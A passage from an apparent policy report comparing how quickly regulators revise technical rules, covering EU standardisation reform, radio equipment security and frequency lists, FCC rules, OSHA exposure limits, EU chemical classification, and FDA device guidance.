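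Deadlines alone would probably not cut the average to four years. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, has asked for a binding limit of 9 to 12 months on preparing requests. If the Commission met that limit and kept citation at 0.7 years, and the standards bodies offered every standard immediately, the average would fall to between 4.6 and 4.9 years. Reaching four years would also require cutting drafting time from 3.1 years to less than 2.5. CEN and CENELEC now take longer than that even for ordinary standards, which don't have to wait for consultants.

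Outside specifications could close the gap because they are already written. A few of them would lower the average time even if CEN's committees worked no faster, but a manufacturer waiting on one of those committees would wait just as long. Interim outputs would give firms something usable earlier. The reasoning in *James Elliott* presumably applies to both, though. If following a text earns a legal presumption, someone still has to check that the text is adequate, and an unfinished text may need more checking than a finished one.

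### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission normally adopts common specifications through an implementing act, and manufacturers can use them to show compliance as they would a harmonised standard. Ashton, in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces this fallback to a 2016 directive on the accessibility of public websites. More and more product laws have included it since. The law on the European Health Data Space makes common specifications the main method rather than a fallback.

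On 9 June 2026 Parliament and Council reached a political deal to add the fallback to a range of older product laws. The Commission may use it without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and must then report which other measures it tried and why they failed. The power expires after 48 months. The Commission takes 1.7 years on average just to prepare a request for a standard, so it would have to start quickly to make much use of the power.

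Common specifications don't require consensus among national standards bodies, and the procedure for an implementing act can take only months. But someone still has to work out how a hoist brake should perform and how to test it. The Commission has far fewer engineers than the standards committees and may have to turn to some of the same experts. The fallback could therefore be slow unless a good text already exists. It also gives the Commission some leverage over standards bodies, which might lose the work if they miss a deadline.

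Industry groups have objected to common specifications for years. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, published by UNE, Spain's standards body, calls the process for adopting them unclear and not transparent, and warns against creating a parallel system. Kommerskollegium wants them kept for well-defined exceptional cases, with safeguards for openness and participation in the drafting. The complaint is fair, because slow standardisation is usually defended as giving everyone affected a say, and a Commission text written by a few contractors behind closed doors would be quicker partly because it left people out. The June deal only encourages the Commission to name any third parties who help with the drafting.

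### Objections to the reform

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of the October proposal but object to much of the method. Their paper *Shaping the Future of European Standardization* asks lawmakers to address the actual sources of delay, through earlier coordination and more predictable assessment and citation, and to avoid parallel routes. They would rather bring in outside specifications through their own hub. They have an interest in this, because parallel routes would end their exclusive position. But fragmentation would still be a problem. According to the evaluation, the present system has helped remove conflicting national standards, and a manufacturer would gain little from getting a standard sooner if a rival text set different requirements for the same product.

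Small businesses, which have less to gain from protecting CEN, share some of this concern. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three of their organisations warn against using common specifications except as a strict last resort and against relying on newly designated standards organisations. They also fear that the cost of free access to standards will reduce the funding for small firms' experts to attend committees. They support citing technical specifications, which could give their members a presumption of conformity sooner. In December, they repeated their call for stronger representation in SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

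Before the proposal appeared, DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) argued that the real problems lay in implementation and that a complete overhaul would distract from fixing them. The time recently saved in offering and citation gives this argument some support, because it required no new law. But it amounts to half a year at most, and opening requests to other organisations would require changing the regulation. Software groups have been more welcoming of the proposal. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, Adach (2026) argues that the present system has adapted too little to fast-moving software and that open-source communities stand to benefit from the change.

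ANEC favours nearly the opposite approach to the standards bodies. According to Ashton, it wants to replace the current system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission, staffed by legal and technical experts who could also assess standards against fundamental rights. This change might reduce the back-and-forth between committees and consultants, but would lose much of the unpaid expertise the current system relies on.

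Meanwhile, CEN and CENELEC are changing their own procedures. Their training session for committee officers, *The EN Development Process* (2026), covers shorter voting phases. They have also approved a new type of document, the European Agile Specification, which they intend to produce much faster than a full standard. KAN, the German commission that follows workplace safety standards, notes in *European Agile Specification* that this type of document might eventually give a presumption of conformity. If the Commission's plan for interim outputs becomes law, the new specification would be an obvious candidate for that role.

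The Commission announced in February 2022 that it would evaluate the 2012 regulation, published the results in June 2025, and proposed a replacement 16 months later. Parliament and Council are now examining the proposal, and the 2012 regulation stays in force until they agree.

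## Radio equipment and spectrum: a slow security rule and a regularly revised frequency list

The European Commission has had the power to impose security requirements on baby monitors, smartwatches and other connected radio devices since 2014, but it first used that power in October 2021. That accounts for most of the delay, and late standards added another year. The Commission updated its list of frequencies for small wireless devices, another rule for the same industry, four times between 2014 and the day the security requirements applied.

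### Eleven years to a security requirement

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 contains three requirements that at first applied to no products. Equipment must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must support protection against fraud. The directive let the Commission decide by delegated act which kinds of equipment each requirement should cover, and set no deadline.

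The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) applies the network requirement to any radio equipment that can communicate over the internet. The privacy requirement covers such equipment if it can process personal data, and also toys, childcare equipment and wearables that never go online. The fraud requirement covers internet-connected devices that let their owners transfer money. The Commission's concerns included devices that record children and devices whose settings a stranger could access with a default password.

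| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Directive creates the power | 16 April 2014 | |
| Commission adopts the regulation | 29 October 2021 | 7 years 6 months |
| Requirements originally due to apply | 1 August 2024 | 2 years 9 months |
| Requirements apply | 1 August 2025 | 1 year |

The total is 11 years and three months, and the missing standards account for at least one year of it. They may also have lengthened the original transition period, since the Commission could probably have set a shorter one if manufacturers had already had a standard to follow.

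Only some of this time counts as revision lag, because having the power to act in 2014 doesn't prove that anyone knew of a particular hazard then. The hazard was obvious by late 2016, when the Mirai malware had taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, many of them through default passwords, and its operators had used them to knock large websites offline. Measured from then, the lag is nearly nine years. The regulation gives no date for the start of drafting, so it's unclear how much of the five years between Mirai and adoption passed before work began. Little of that time can have gone into engineering, because the three requirements already existed and the Commission's task was to choose the products, weigh the costs and consult national experts.

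### What the missing standards cost

On 5 August 2022, nine months after adopting the regulation, the Commission asked CEN and Cenelec to deliver standards by 30 September 2023. That left less than 14 months for work that takes 3.1 years on average, and nobody had written harmonised standards on these subjects for such equipment before. The two bodies asked for at least nine more months, which would have moved delivery to mid-2024 at the earliest. That was only a month before the requirements were due to apply, and the standards would still have had to be cited.

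The European Commission responded by moving the application date in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023). It acknowledged that harmonised standards are voluntary but called compliance without them "very cumbersome". The amendment changed only one date and corrected one error, yet it took months. National experts unanimously approved the draft on 30 May 2023, the Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 27 October, after the deadline for the standards had passed.

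The Commission cited the three standards, EN 18031-1, -2 and -3, at the end of January 2025, two and a half years after requesting them. That part of the process takes about 4.4 years on average, so the standards were late mainly because the schedule was unrealistic. If the Commission had sent the request on the day it adopted the regulation, and the later steps had taken the same time, it would have cited the standards in April 2024, more than three months before the original application date. The one-year postponement might then have been unnecessary.

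The citation also came with restrictions. EN 18031-3, the part on fraud, sets out four ways to secure software updates: digital signatures, secure communication, access control or another method. The European Commission (2025) judged that none of them was sufficient alone for equipment that handles financial assets, so following that clause gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity with the fraud requirement. Ezurio's *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138*, a summary by a maker of wireless modules, also lists a restriction on the password clauses, which matters for products that let the user go without a password.

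The restrictions were a reasonable compromise because the Commission could release most of the text without sending all of it back to the committee. But firms that had designed their products around the restricted clauses had only six months to redesign them or find another way to show that they met the law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act takes over

The security regulation will apply for two years and four months, slightly less time than its standards took. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals it from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The Act also covers software and equipment without a radio, and its requirements include everything in the three older requirements. After the repeal, authorities can still use the old regulation to check radio equipment sold while it applied.

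This time the Commission asked for standards sooner, on 3 February 2025, just over three months after Parliament and Council signed the Act. By July 2026 it was proposing to extend some of the deadlines. The table combines the original dates, from the CRA Guide, with those in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026).

| Subject | Items requested | Original deadline | Proposed deadline |
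|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based design, and handling of vulnerabilities | 2 | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| Particular products, such as routers or smart locks | 26 | 30 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Other general security requirements | 13 | 30 October 2027 | 30 October 2027 |

The first standards narrowly missed even the later date. IBF Solutions (2026), a product safety consultancy, reported that CEN and Cenelec planned to ratify the standards on vocabulary and general principles on 2 November, and they were published on the 18th. The European Commission said then that more than 30 others were still being developed. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI released final drafts in August for 17 product types, including browsers, password managers and internet-connected toys. ETSI expected to finish them in December,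 although comments on some were open until mid-November.

The Commission has recently taken an average of 0.7 years to cite a standard. At that pace, it would cite a standard offered at the end of December 2026 in September 2027, three months before the Act applies. Citation for the 13 items due in October 2027 would come about seven months after the Act applies. The draft meant to cover those items has not yet completed a public enquiry, according to Applus+ Laboratories, a testing company.

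The product standards matter more in the short term. Most manufacturers can assess their own products under the Act, with or without a standard. But for many products the Act classes as important, such as routers and password managers, a manufacturer needs a cited standard or an accepted equivalent to avoid an outside assessment. If the standards are late again, the Commission can't postpone the application date as it did for radio equipment, because the date is in the Act itself and only Parliament and Council can change it.

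### Nine revisions of a frequency list

Alarms, car immobilisers, contactless tags and medical implants all transmit at low power over short distances. In November 2006 the Commission adopted a decision listing the frequencies that such short-range devices may use across the EU, and the conditions for using them. A device that meets these conditions needs no individual licence. A typical entry allows animal implants to transmit between 315 and 600 kHz for at most 10% of the time, and limits the strength of their magnetic field ten metres away.

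The Commission arranged for revisions before it adopted the list. In July 2006 it gave the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), where national radio regulators work together, a permanent mandate to report every year on what needed changing. The Commission has since amended the list nine times, most recently in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/105* (2025).

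| Amendment | Adopted | Months since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 2008 | 18 |
| Second | May 2009 | 12 |
| Third | June 2010 | 13 |
| Fourth | December 2011 | 18 |
| Fifth | December 2013 | 24 |
| Sixth | August 2017 | 44 |
| Seventh | August 2019 | 24 |
| Eighth | February 2022 | 30 |
| Ninth | January 2025 | 35 |

The mean interval between amendments is 24 months, but it rose from 17 months for the first five to 33 months for the last four. The change is mostly in how long CEPT has to prepare its proposals. The longer gap between "annual" updates was planned, since the Commission's timetable for the ninth gave CEPT from November 2021 until March 2024, and CEPT delivered on time. The Commission's own part doesn't seem to be the main reason for the slowdown, as it took ten months to turn CEPT's first report into a decision, six for the second and ten for the ninth.

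### How a device gets onto the list

A proposal usually starts with manufacturers that want to sell a device the current list doesn't allow. They take the proposal to ETSI, which describes the device and the spectrum it needs in a document for CEPT. CEPT then studies whether the device would interfere with existing users of the same or neighbouring frequencies. If the results are acceptable, CEPT adds the device to its own recommendation on short-range devices. This recommendation isn't binding on countries, but CEPT can change it often. CEPT amended it in both February and October 2026.

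The EU update takes suitable entries from that recommendation. The Commission sends CEPT a guidance letter setting priorities, and CEPT drafts a report and puts it out for public consultation. The Commission then turns the final report into an implementing decision, which sets a deadline for countries to make the frequencies in each new entry available.

Security scanners went through this process in the ninth update. CEPT had already published a technical study of them when it proposed two new entries between 69.8 and 80.5 GHz (CEPT, 2024). The Commission adopted the update in January 2025, and the new entries were due to apply from 1 July.

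The list doesn't remove every delay for manufacturers, because devices must also meet the Radio Equipment Directive, and the harmonised standards that help them do so have their own timetable. The European Commission cited revised standards for short-range devices in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2499* (2025), adopted 11 months after the list's ninth update.

A regular revision cycle doesn't guarantee that mistakes are corrected quickly. CEPT once advised deleting two entries for animal implants because it believed that more general entries already covered them. ETSI later pointed out that the implants used a narrower band than CEPT had assumed, and so exceeded the general limit on power density. The Commission removed the entries in the sixth amendment and restored them only in the ninth, almost seven and a half years later. CEPT doesn't date ETSI's warning, so some of that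 time may have passed before anyone noticed the mistake. The same update added conditions for certain radio tags that CEPT had overlooked since 2007. That omission probably did little harm, because ETSI's standard already contained them.

### Two American comparisons

The FCC had revised just over half of the broadcasting rules in Wagner and colleagues' sample. It also needs to regularly update its broadband benchmark, the minimum speed at which it counts a connection as broadband. The FCC raised the benchmark to 4 megabits per second for downloads and 1 for uploads in 2010, to 25 and 3 in 2015, and to 100 and 20 in 2024.

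The FCC is legally required to examine every year whether broadband is reaching Americans quickly enough. Despite this annual review, a narrow subject and expert staff, it left its benchmark speed for broadband unchanged for nine years. Choosing a new speed takes far less technical work than checking whether a scanner interferes with a radar, but it has political consequences. A higher benchmark makes more homes count as unserved, and the FCC must by law act if it finds that deployment is too slow.

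The FCC's limits on human exposure to radio waves date from 1996, before Wi-Fi and smartphones. In 2013 the agency opened an inquiry into whether to revise them, and in December 2019 it decided to keep them. In August 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled, in *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC*, that the agency had not adequately explained why the limits protect people against harms other than cancer. The court faulted the FCC for relying on conclusory statements from the Food and Drug Administration and for failing to respond properly to evidence about children and long-term exposure.

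The court took no position on the science, left the limits in force and set no deadline for a better explanation. Three years later the FCC still had not provided one. The limits may be adequate, so their age alone doesn't show that revision has lagged. But the FCC took more than six years to decide to keep them unchanged, and the court found that it had not justified that decision.

### Why the frequency list moves faster

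Individual updates to the frequency list are not especially quick. The Commission sent its guidance letter for the ninth update on 21 October 2021, eight days before it adopted the security regulation. The new frequency entries were due to apply on 1 July 2025, and the security requirements applied on 1 August. Both dates were about three years and nine months after October 2021. But in that month the frequency update had yet to be drafted, consulted on and adopted, while the Commission had already spent years preparing the security regulation.

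The list's biggest advantage is that work on the next revision starts without anyone having to persuade others to reopen the rule. The guidance letter for the ninth update went out before the Commission had adopted the eighth. CEPT's standing role also helps, because its specialists can study a device between updates and have the results ready when the next one begins. CEN and Cenelec, by contrast, had to start the radio security standards from scratch.

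The frequency list's narrow scope also reduces the number of updates it needs. CEPT tries to avoid reserving frequencies for particular applications, and one of the list's categories covers any kind of device that meets the technical conditions, so a manufacturer can often put a new product on the market without any change to the list.

Most entries in the frequency list also deal with an easier subject than security. Engineers can measure a transmitter's power and calculate how far away it will disturb another receiver, whereas security depends on what attackers will try, and a test that was adequate last year may miss a new method. Manufacturers also have good reason to supply the evidence for a new frequency entry and press for a decision, because the entry lets them sell something. A security requirement costs them money, while much of the benefit goes to customers and to strangers whose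 websites would otherwise come under attack.

CEPT's own record supports this explanation. Its members could not agree on further work on spectrum sharing, especially in the crowded band around 2.4 GHz that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use, and CEPT asked the Commission to leave the topic out of the next guidance letter. The same experts, working to the same timetable, did make progress on scanners and implants. The two-year average covers only the changes they agreed on.

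The frequency list is an easier subject, but that can't explain the whole difference in speed. Writing the security standards was difficult, but CEN, Cenelec and the Commission got from request to citation in two and a half years. The longest delay came earlier, while the Commission was deciding which products to cover, with no timetable obliging it to decide. A duty to review the question every two years would have forced the Commission to consider it soon after Mirai, though it might still have chosen to wait, as the FCC's benchmark shows.

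## Chemicals: workplace exposure limits and the EU classification list

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has no legal duty to review its chemical exposure limits at regular intervals, and most of them date from 1971. The European Commission revised the EU's list of hazardous chemicals 14 times in the list's first 11 years. Part of the difference is that classifying a chemical's hazards is simpler than setting an exposure limit.

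### How OSHA got its limits

A permissible exposure limit caps the concentration of a substance in workplace air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The 1970 law that created OSHA gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without public comment. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 425 limits at once this way. Most came from rules for government contractors, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). Those rules used a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. The limits were meant as a starting point. They mainly addressed a chemical's immediate effects and took little account of diseases that develop over years of lower exposure.

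ACGIH updates its list every year. OSHA can change a limit only through notice and comment, with a public hearing if anyone asks for one. Courts then review its evidence more strictly than they do for most agencies. By 1988 OSHA had issued standards for only 24 individual substances. At that pace it would have needed about 300 years to cover the 428 substances it wanted to regulate next.

### 428 limits in one rule

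OSHA tried to set exposure limits for 428 substances in a single rule. It began work in October 1987, published a proposal in June 1988 and adopted the rule in January 1989. The rule lowered the limits for 212 substances, set limits for 164 that had none, and left 52 unchanged. About 90% of the limits matched ACGIH's recommendations. OSHA discussed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms, and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

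Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence for the limits was insufficient, while the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, thought the limits were too weak and sued as well. Together they contested only 23 limits, but in 1992 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down all 428.

The judges did not object to a single rule covering many substances, but they held that OSHA had to support each limit with its own evidence (Justia, *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*). This followed from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. Under that decision, OSHA must show that workers face a "significant" risk at the existing limit before lowering it. OSHA must also show that employers have the technology to meet the new limit and can afford it, and the Eleventh Circuit required this for each affected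 industry.

OSHA's treatment of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, shows why the judges were dissatisfied. Only dry cleaners would bear the cost within the "personal services" sector, but OSHA compared that cost with the sales and profits of the whole sector, including funeral homes and beauty shops. The dry cleaners claimed that the impact on them was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA did not examine the costs for firms that degrease metal parts, the solvent's other main users. The unions also had a good argument that the limit was too lenient, because OSHA had set it at 25 parts per million despite estimating 6.4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 parts per million. The court could not tell from OSHA's explanation whether 25 was too strict or too lenient.

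If ten industries used each of the 428 substances, OSHA would have to make 428 separate findings on risk, 4,280 on technology and 4,280 on cost, or nearly 9,000 in all. OSHA had avoided most of this work by analysing broad sectors and relying on general statements about ventilation and other controls.

The court had found real defects. OSHA had cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. Its new limit for vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would have left a risk of 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, although the agency treats one in 1,000 as clearly significant. But the ruling restored the 1971 limits, which OSHA had never had to justify in this way, even for substances whose new limits nobody had contested. The judges could perhaps have left the uncontested new limits in force while OSHA repaired its reasoning, as the D.C. Circuit later did with the FCC's limits on radio waves.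 They accepted that a combined rule might be the only practical way to update the limits, but said OSHA would need Congress to change the law first.

OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits on 23 March 1993, less than three months after the deadline for employers to meet them with permanent controls such as ventilation (OSHA, 1993). It formally revoked them that June.

In 1995 OSHA tried again on a much smaller scale. It identified 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then studied seven in detail for several years, but it proposed no new limits. For some of the seven, workers' exposure had already fallen or industry had introduced controls voluntarily, so part of the delay did little harm. For others, OSHA decided that the remaining analysis would take too many staff. While defending the 1989 rule, it had promised to reconsider four substances, including the solvent trichloroethylene,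 in its next round of updates, but none of them was among the seven it studied.

### Why an OSHA standard takes more than seven years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. Its report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that they took an average of seven years and nine months. About four and a half of those years came before OSHA proposed the standard. The slowest standard, on scaffolding at building sites, took 19 years. The quickest, the 1989 rule that the court struck down, took 15 months.

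GAO counted from the date OSHA first announced work on a standard, so its figure for benzene is only 4.2 years, from July 1983 to September 1987. But the Supreme Court had struck down OSHA's previous benzene standard in 1980, and workers waited seven years for the replacement. GAO's average also leaves out unfinished standards, including one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997.

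The average time to complete a standard rose from 70 months for those finished in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, so the process doesn't seem to have slowed steadily. The drop in the number of standards finished is much clearer, from 24 in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s to ten in the 2000s.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays:

- **Procedure.** Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. If OSHA needs an industry survey, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year.
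- **Changing priorities.** The political appointees who run OSHA typically stay for about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes, and new ones often change the agenda. In the late 1990s, nearly 50 of the agency's standards staff worked on a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, compared with the usual five or so. OSHA finished that rule a year after proposing it, but other standards had to wait, and Congress then annulled it.
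- **Court review.** To satisfy the courts, OSHA studies how each industry uses a substance. It relies partly on visits to workplaces, but usually needs the employer's permission.

GAO did not measure how much time each of these added. It did find that standards on physical safety took about two years longer on average than standards on health hazards, although several experts thought that health standards were harder to write. This suggests that the scientific work on health risks is not the main cause of delay.

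### Did deadlines make OSHA faster?

Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 months for the rest, as calculated from GAO's figures. The timetables help explain why health standards were quicker, since six of the nine dealt with health.

The nine standards with deadlines took about half as long, but the deadlines may not explain the whole difference because these standards had other advantages. For at least three of them, Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedure, such as taking comments on a proposal, which would have saved time even without a deadline. Congress and the courts are also probably more likely to intervene when the evidence is strong, there is public pressure to act, or OSHA has already done much of the work. And a deadline may speed up one standard by taking staff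 away from others, as happened with the rule on repetitive strain. Nine cases are too few to separate these effects.

Deadlines probably do help somewhat, because they make it harder for new leaders to drop a standard. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that deadlines had helped them regulate toxic air pollutants. The law also requires the EPA to review those standards at least every eight years. But the EPA doesn't have to do much of the work that OSHA does, because Congress listed the pollutants and the EPA can base a standard on available technology without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous.

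If workers face "grave danger", OSHA can also issue an emergency temporary standard that applies immediately, but the agency must replace it with a permanent one within six months. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. One of the five would have lowered the asbestos limit. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but in 1984 a court found the estimate too uncertain. The judges also thought the emergency standard unnecessary because OSHA was on course to issue a permanent one within a year, but OSHA did not issue it until June 1986.

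### Silica: 43 years to halve a limit

Cutting or drilling stone, brick or concrete releases fine silica dust, which can cause silicosis, a fatal lung disease. OSHA's original silica limits were formulas, some based on obsolete methods of measuring dust. For most workplaces outside construction, they allowed about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that advises OSHA, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms.

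| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH recommends a limit of 50 | 1974 | |
| OSHA begins work on a new standard | 1997 | 23 years |
| OSHA sends a draft to the White House | February 2011 | about 14 years |
| OSHA publishes the proposal | September 2013 | 2 years 7 months |
| OSHA adopts the standard | March 2016 | 2 years 6 months |
| Standard applies to construction | September 2017 | 1 year 6 months |

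Most other industries had until June 2018 to comply. The starting delay was about 23 years, the making time 19 and the transition period one and a half. NIOSH can recommend a limit without proving everything OSHA has to prove, so 1974 may be too early a starting point. But even counting from 1997, the revision took about 20 years. OSHA adopted the same limit NIOSH had recommended 42 years earlier, so most of the time was not spent finding a better one.

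White House review took up about 14% of the time spent making OSHA's crystalline silica rule, compared with the 3% to 9% typical of economically significant rules. When OSHA submitted the draft, *OSHA's crystalline silica rule close to publication*, in Safety+Health, reported that the proposal was due that April, but it came out more than two years later.

Miners are still waiting for the new silica limit to be enforced. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, a separate agency, adopted the same limit as OSHA in 2024. It has several advantages over OSHA, including a single industry to regulate, inspectors who visit every mine at least twice a year, and less demanding court review. But another federal appeals court suspended the rule's compliance deadlines, and in April 2026 the agency said it would postpone enforcement. That November it proposed changes to the requirements for monitoring,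 medical checks and respirators, while keeping the limit at 50 micrograms per cubic meter, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). The revision lag for mines is now 52 years and still growing, because the agency has revised its text but is not yet enforcing the new limit.

### Exposure limits in 2026

OSHA says on its website that many of its exposure limits are outdated and inadequate for protecting workers' health. Since 1970, it has set new limits through full rulemaking for only 16 substances or groups of substances. ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reported that 95% of the agency's limits had not changed since 1971. The limits cover only about 470 substances, while American companies make or import more than 7,600 in large quantities.

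OSHA now publishes its legal limits beside those of California, NIOSH and ACGIH, and recommends that employers consider using the alternatives. This gives employers more recent advice, but inspectors can't enforce it as a limit. Many large companies already have stricter limits of their own, so OSHA's older limits probably matter most at firms without health specialists.

Some of the experts GAO interviewed wanted Congress to let OSHA update many limits at once, based on industry consensus standards, without repeating the full analysis for every substance. ACGIH publishes a list of recommended limits that OSHA could draw on, but it objects to turning them into law without further analysis. It considers only health when setting them, not whether employers can measure, achieve or afford a given level. Automatic adoption would also let a private association change legal duties without answering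 to the public.

OSHA is still revising its chemical standards, but mostly not the exposure limits. The hearings it scheduled from August 2026 were mainly about respirator requirements for particular chemicals, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Similarly, in Wagner and colleagues' count, a rule could change many times while its central requirement stayed the same.

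States can update their exposure limits before OSHA does. In November 2026 a California board proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, one of the four substances OSHA had promised to reconsider. The board estimates the change would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 in 1,000 to one in 1,000, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). OSHA still uses its 1971 limit for the solvent.

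### How the EU updates its classification list

A 2008 EU regulation contains a list of substances with harmonised classifications, such as "suspected of causing cancer". Every supplier in the EU must use the listed classification and put the matching warning on the label. The Commission updates the list through "adaptations to technical progress", each of which can add or change many entries.

Titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, went through the usual steps for classification. In 2016 France's health and safety agency, ANSES, proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The proposal went to the European Chemicals Agency, where a committee of scientists nominated by member states had 18 months to give an opinion. In 2017 the committee recommended the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, only when inhaled. The Commission adopted that classification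 by delegated act on 4 October 2019, for powders containing at least 1% of very fine particles. The act appeared in the Official Journal in February 2020, after Parliament and Council had had the chance to object. Companies had to use the new labels from 1 October 2021.

The EU took about three years to adopt France's proposal to classify titanium dioxide, and the classification applied about two years later. The delay before the proposal was longer, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer had called the substance possibly carcinogenic in 2006, ten years before France made it.

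The 2019 act was the 14th adaptation, according to Trace One's *EU General Court judgment on titanium dioxide*. The regulation dates from December 2008, so the Commission adopted an adaptation every nine months on average. That is the average time between adaptations, and a single substance may take longer to get through. Once the committee has given its opinion on a substance, the Commission can usually add it to a batch without starting a separate rulemaking.

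The comparison with OSHA is not quite fair, because the EU committee has less to decide. It decides whether a substance can cause a particular kind of harm, without considering how much of it workers breathe or whether dry cleaners can afford better machines. A classification also doesn't limit the amount in the air. The EU sets binding exposure limits for carcinogens in a separate directive, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on changes to them. Keeping the scientific question separate at least lets the EU update the warnings without first settling the argument over costs.

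### Correcting the entry for titanium dioxide

Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it on 23 November 2022. The scientific committee had relied heavily on a study in which rats inhaled the dust. If a rat's lungs take in more dust than they can clear, tumours may result from the overload rather than from the substance itself. To judge whether this had happened, the committee needed to know how much space the dust took up. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, the court found that the committee had not properly considered the density of the particles. Titanium dioxide particles clump together with gaps between them, so a given weight of dust fills more of the lung than the density of a single particle would suggest.

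France and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. It found that the General Court should not have decided for itself which density was appropriate, since that needed a scientific assessment. But it agreed with the General Court that the committee had overlooked relevant factors (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

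The correction took five years and ten months from the adoption of the act, nearly twice as long as the Commission and the committee had taken to get from the proposal to adoption. Companies had to keep the warning on their labels throughout the appeal, because an appeal to the Court of Justice suspends a General Court judgment that annuls a regulation, though it does not normally suspend other judgments. The German testing laboratory eco-institut (2025) reported that the labelling duty ended only in August 2025. The duty had applied for three years and ten months, more than two and a half of them after a court had found the classification unsound.

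Neither court found that titanium dioxide is safe to inhale. If better evidence shows that it causes cancer, the annulment will have removed a useful warning, and a national authority will have to start again with a new proposal. The Commission's frequent updates offered no obvious shortcut, because changing an entry normally requires a new committee opinion.

The General Court annulled the act only for titanium dioxide, so the other classifications in the 14th adaptation stayed in force. In the American case, by contrast, the court struck down all 428 limits after objections to 23 of them.

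## Medical devices: guidance, standards and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses guidance to set out much of the technical detail it expects from medical device makers. It can revise guidance without the hearings and industry-by-industry findings that OSHA needs for an exposure limit. Even so, the FDA took almost nine years to replace its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity. For some products, it avoids part of the delay by approving a manufacturer's future changes in advance, along with the tests those changes must pass.

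### How long guidance stays in draft

For important guidance, the FDA publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version. Its device centre aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of comments closing, and on all within five years, "as resources permit". *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* traces these targets to agreements with the device industry, which pays fees that help fund the centre's reviews. The results below come from the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

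| Fiscal year of draft | Drafts issued | Action within 3 years | Action within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 29 | 79% | 86% |
| 2017 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 2018 | 24 | 92% | 96% |
| 2019 | 25 | 92% | 96% |
| 2020 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 2021 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 2022 | 15 | 93% | not yet due |

The centre narrowly missed the three-year target for the 2016 drafts and has met it every year since. The target is easier to meet because withdrawing the draft, reopening the comment period or issuing a new draft counts as an "action", just as issuing a final guidance does. The centre has also had fewer drafts to deal with since 2019.

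The centre's three-year deadline runs from the close of comments, so it excludes the time the FDA took to notice a problem and write the draft. In January 2025, for example, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. Comments closed that April, so the centre has until April 2028 to act on the draft. The FDA now hopes to finalise it by the end of September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

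An analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2024) measured how long the FDA took to turn draft guidance into final guidance. The device centre took about a year and a half on average, among the shortest times at the FDA. Across the whole agency, the average rose from under 20 months to over 60 in the dozen years from 2011. The analysis covered only final guidance still in effect, so part of the increase may come from the FDA finishing old drafts. Many other drafts were still unfinished in early 2024, including a large group between four and six years old and at least one more than 30 years old.

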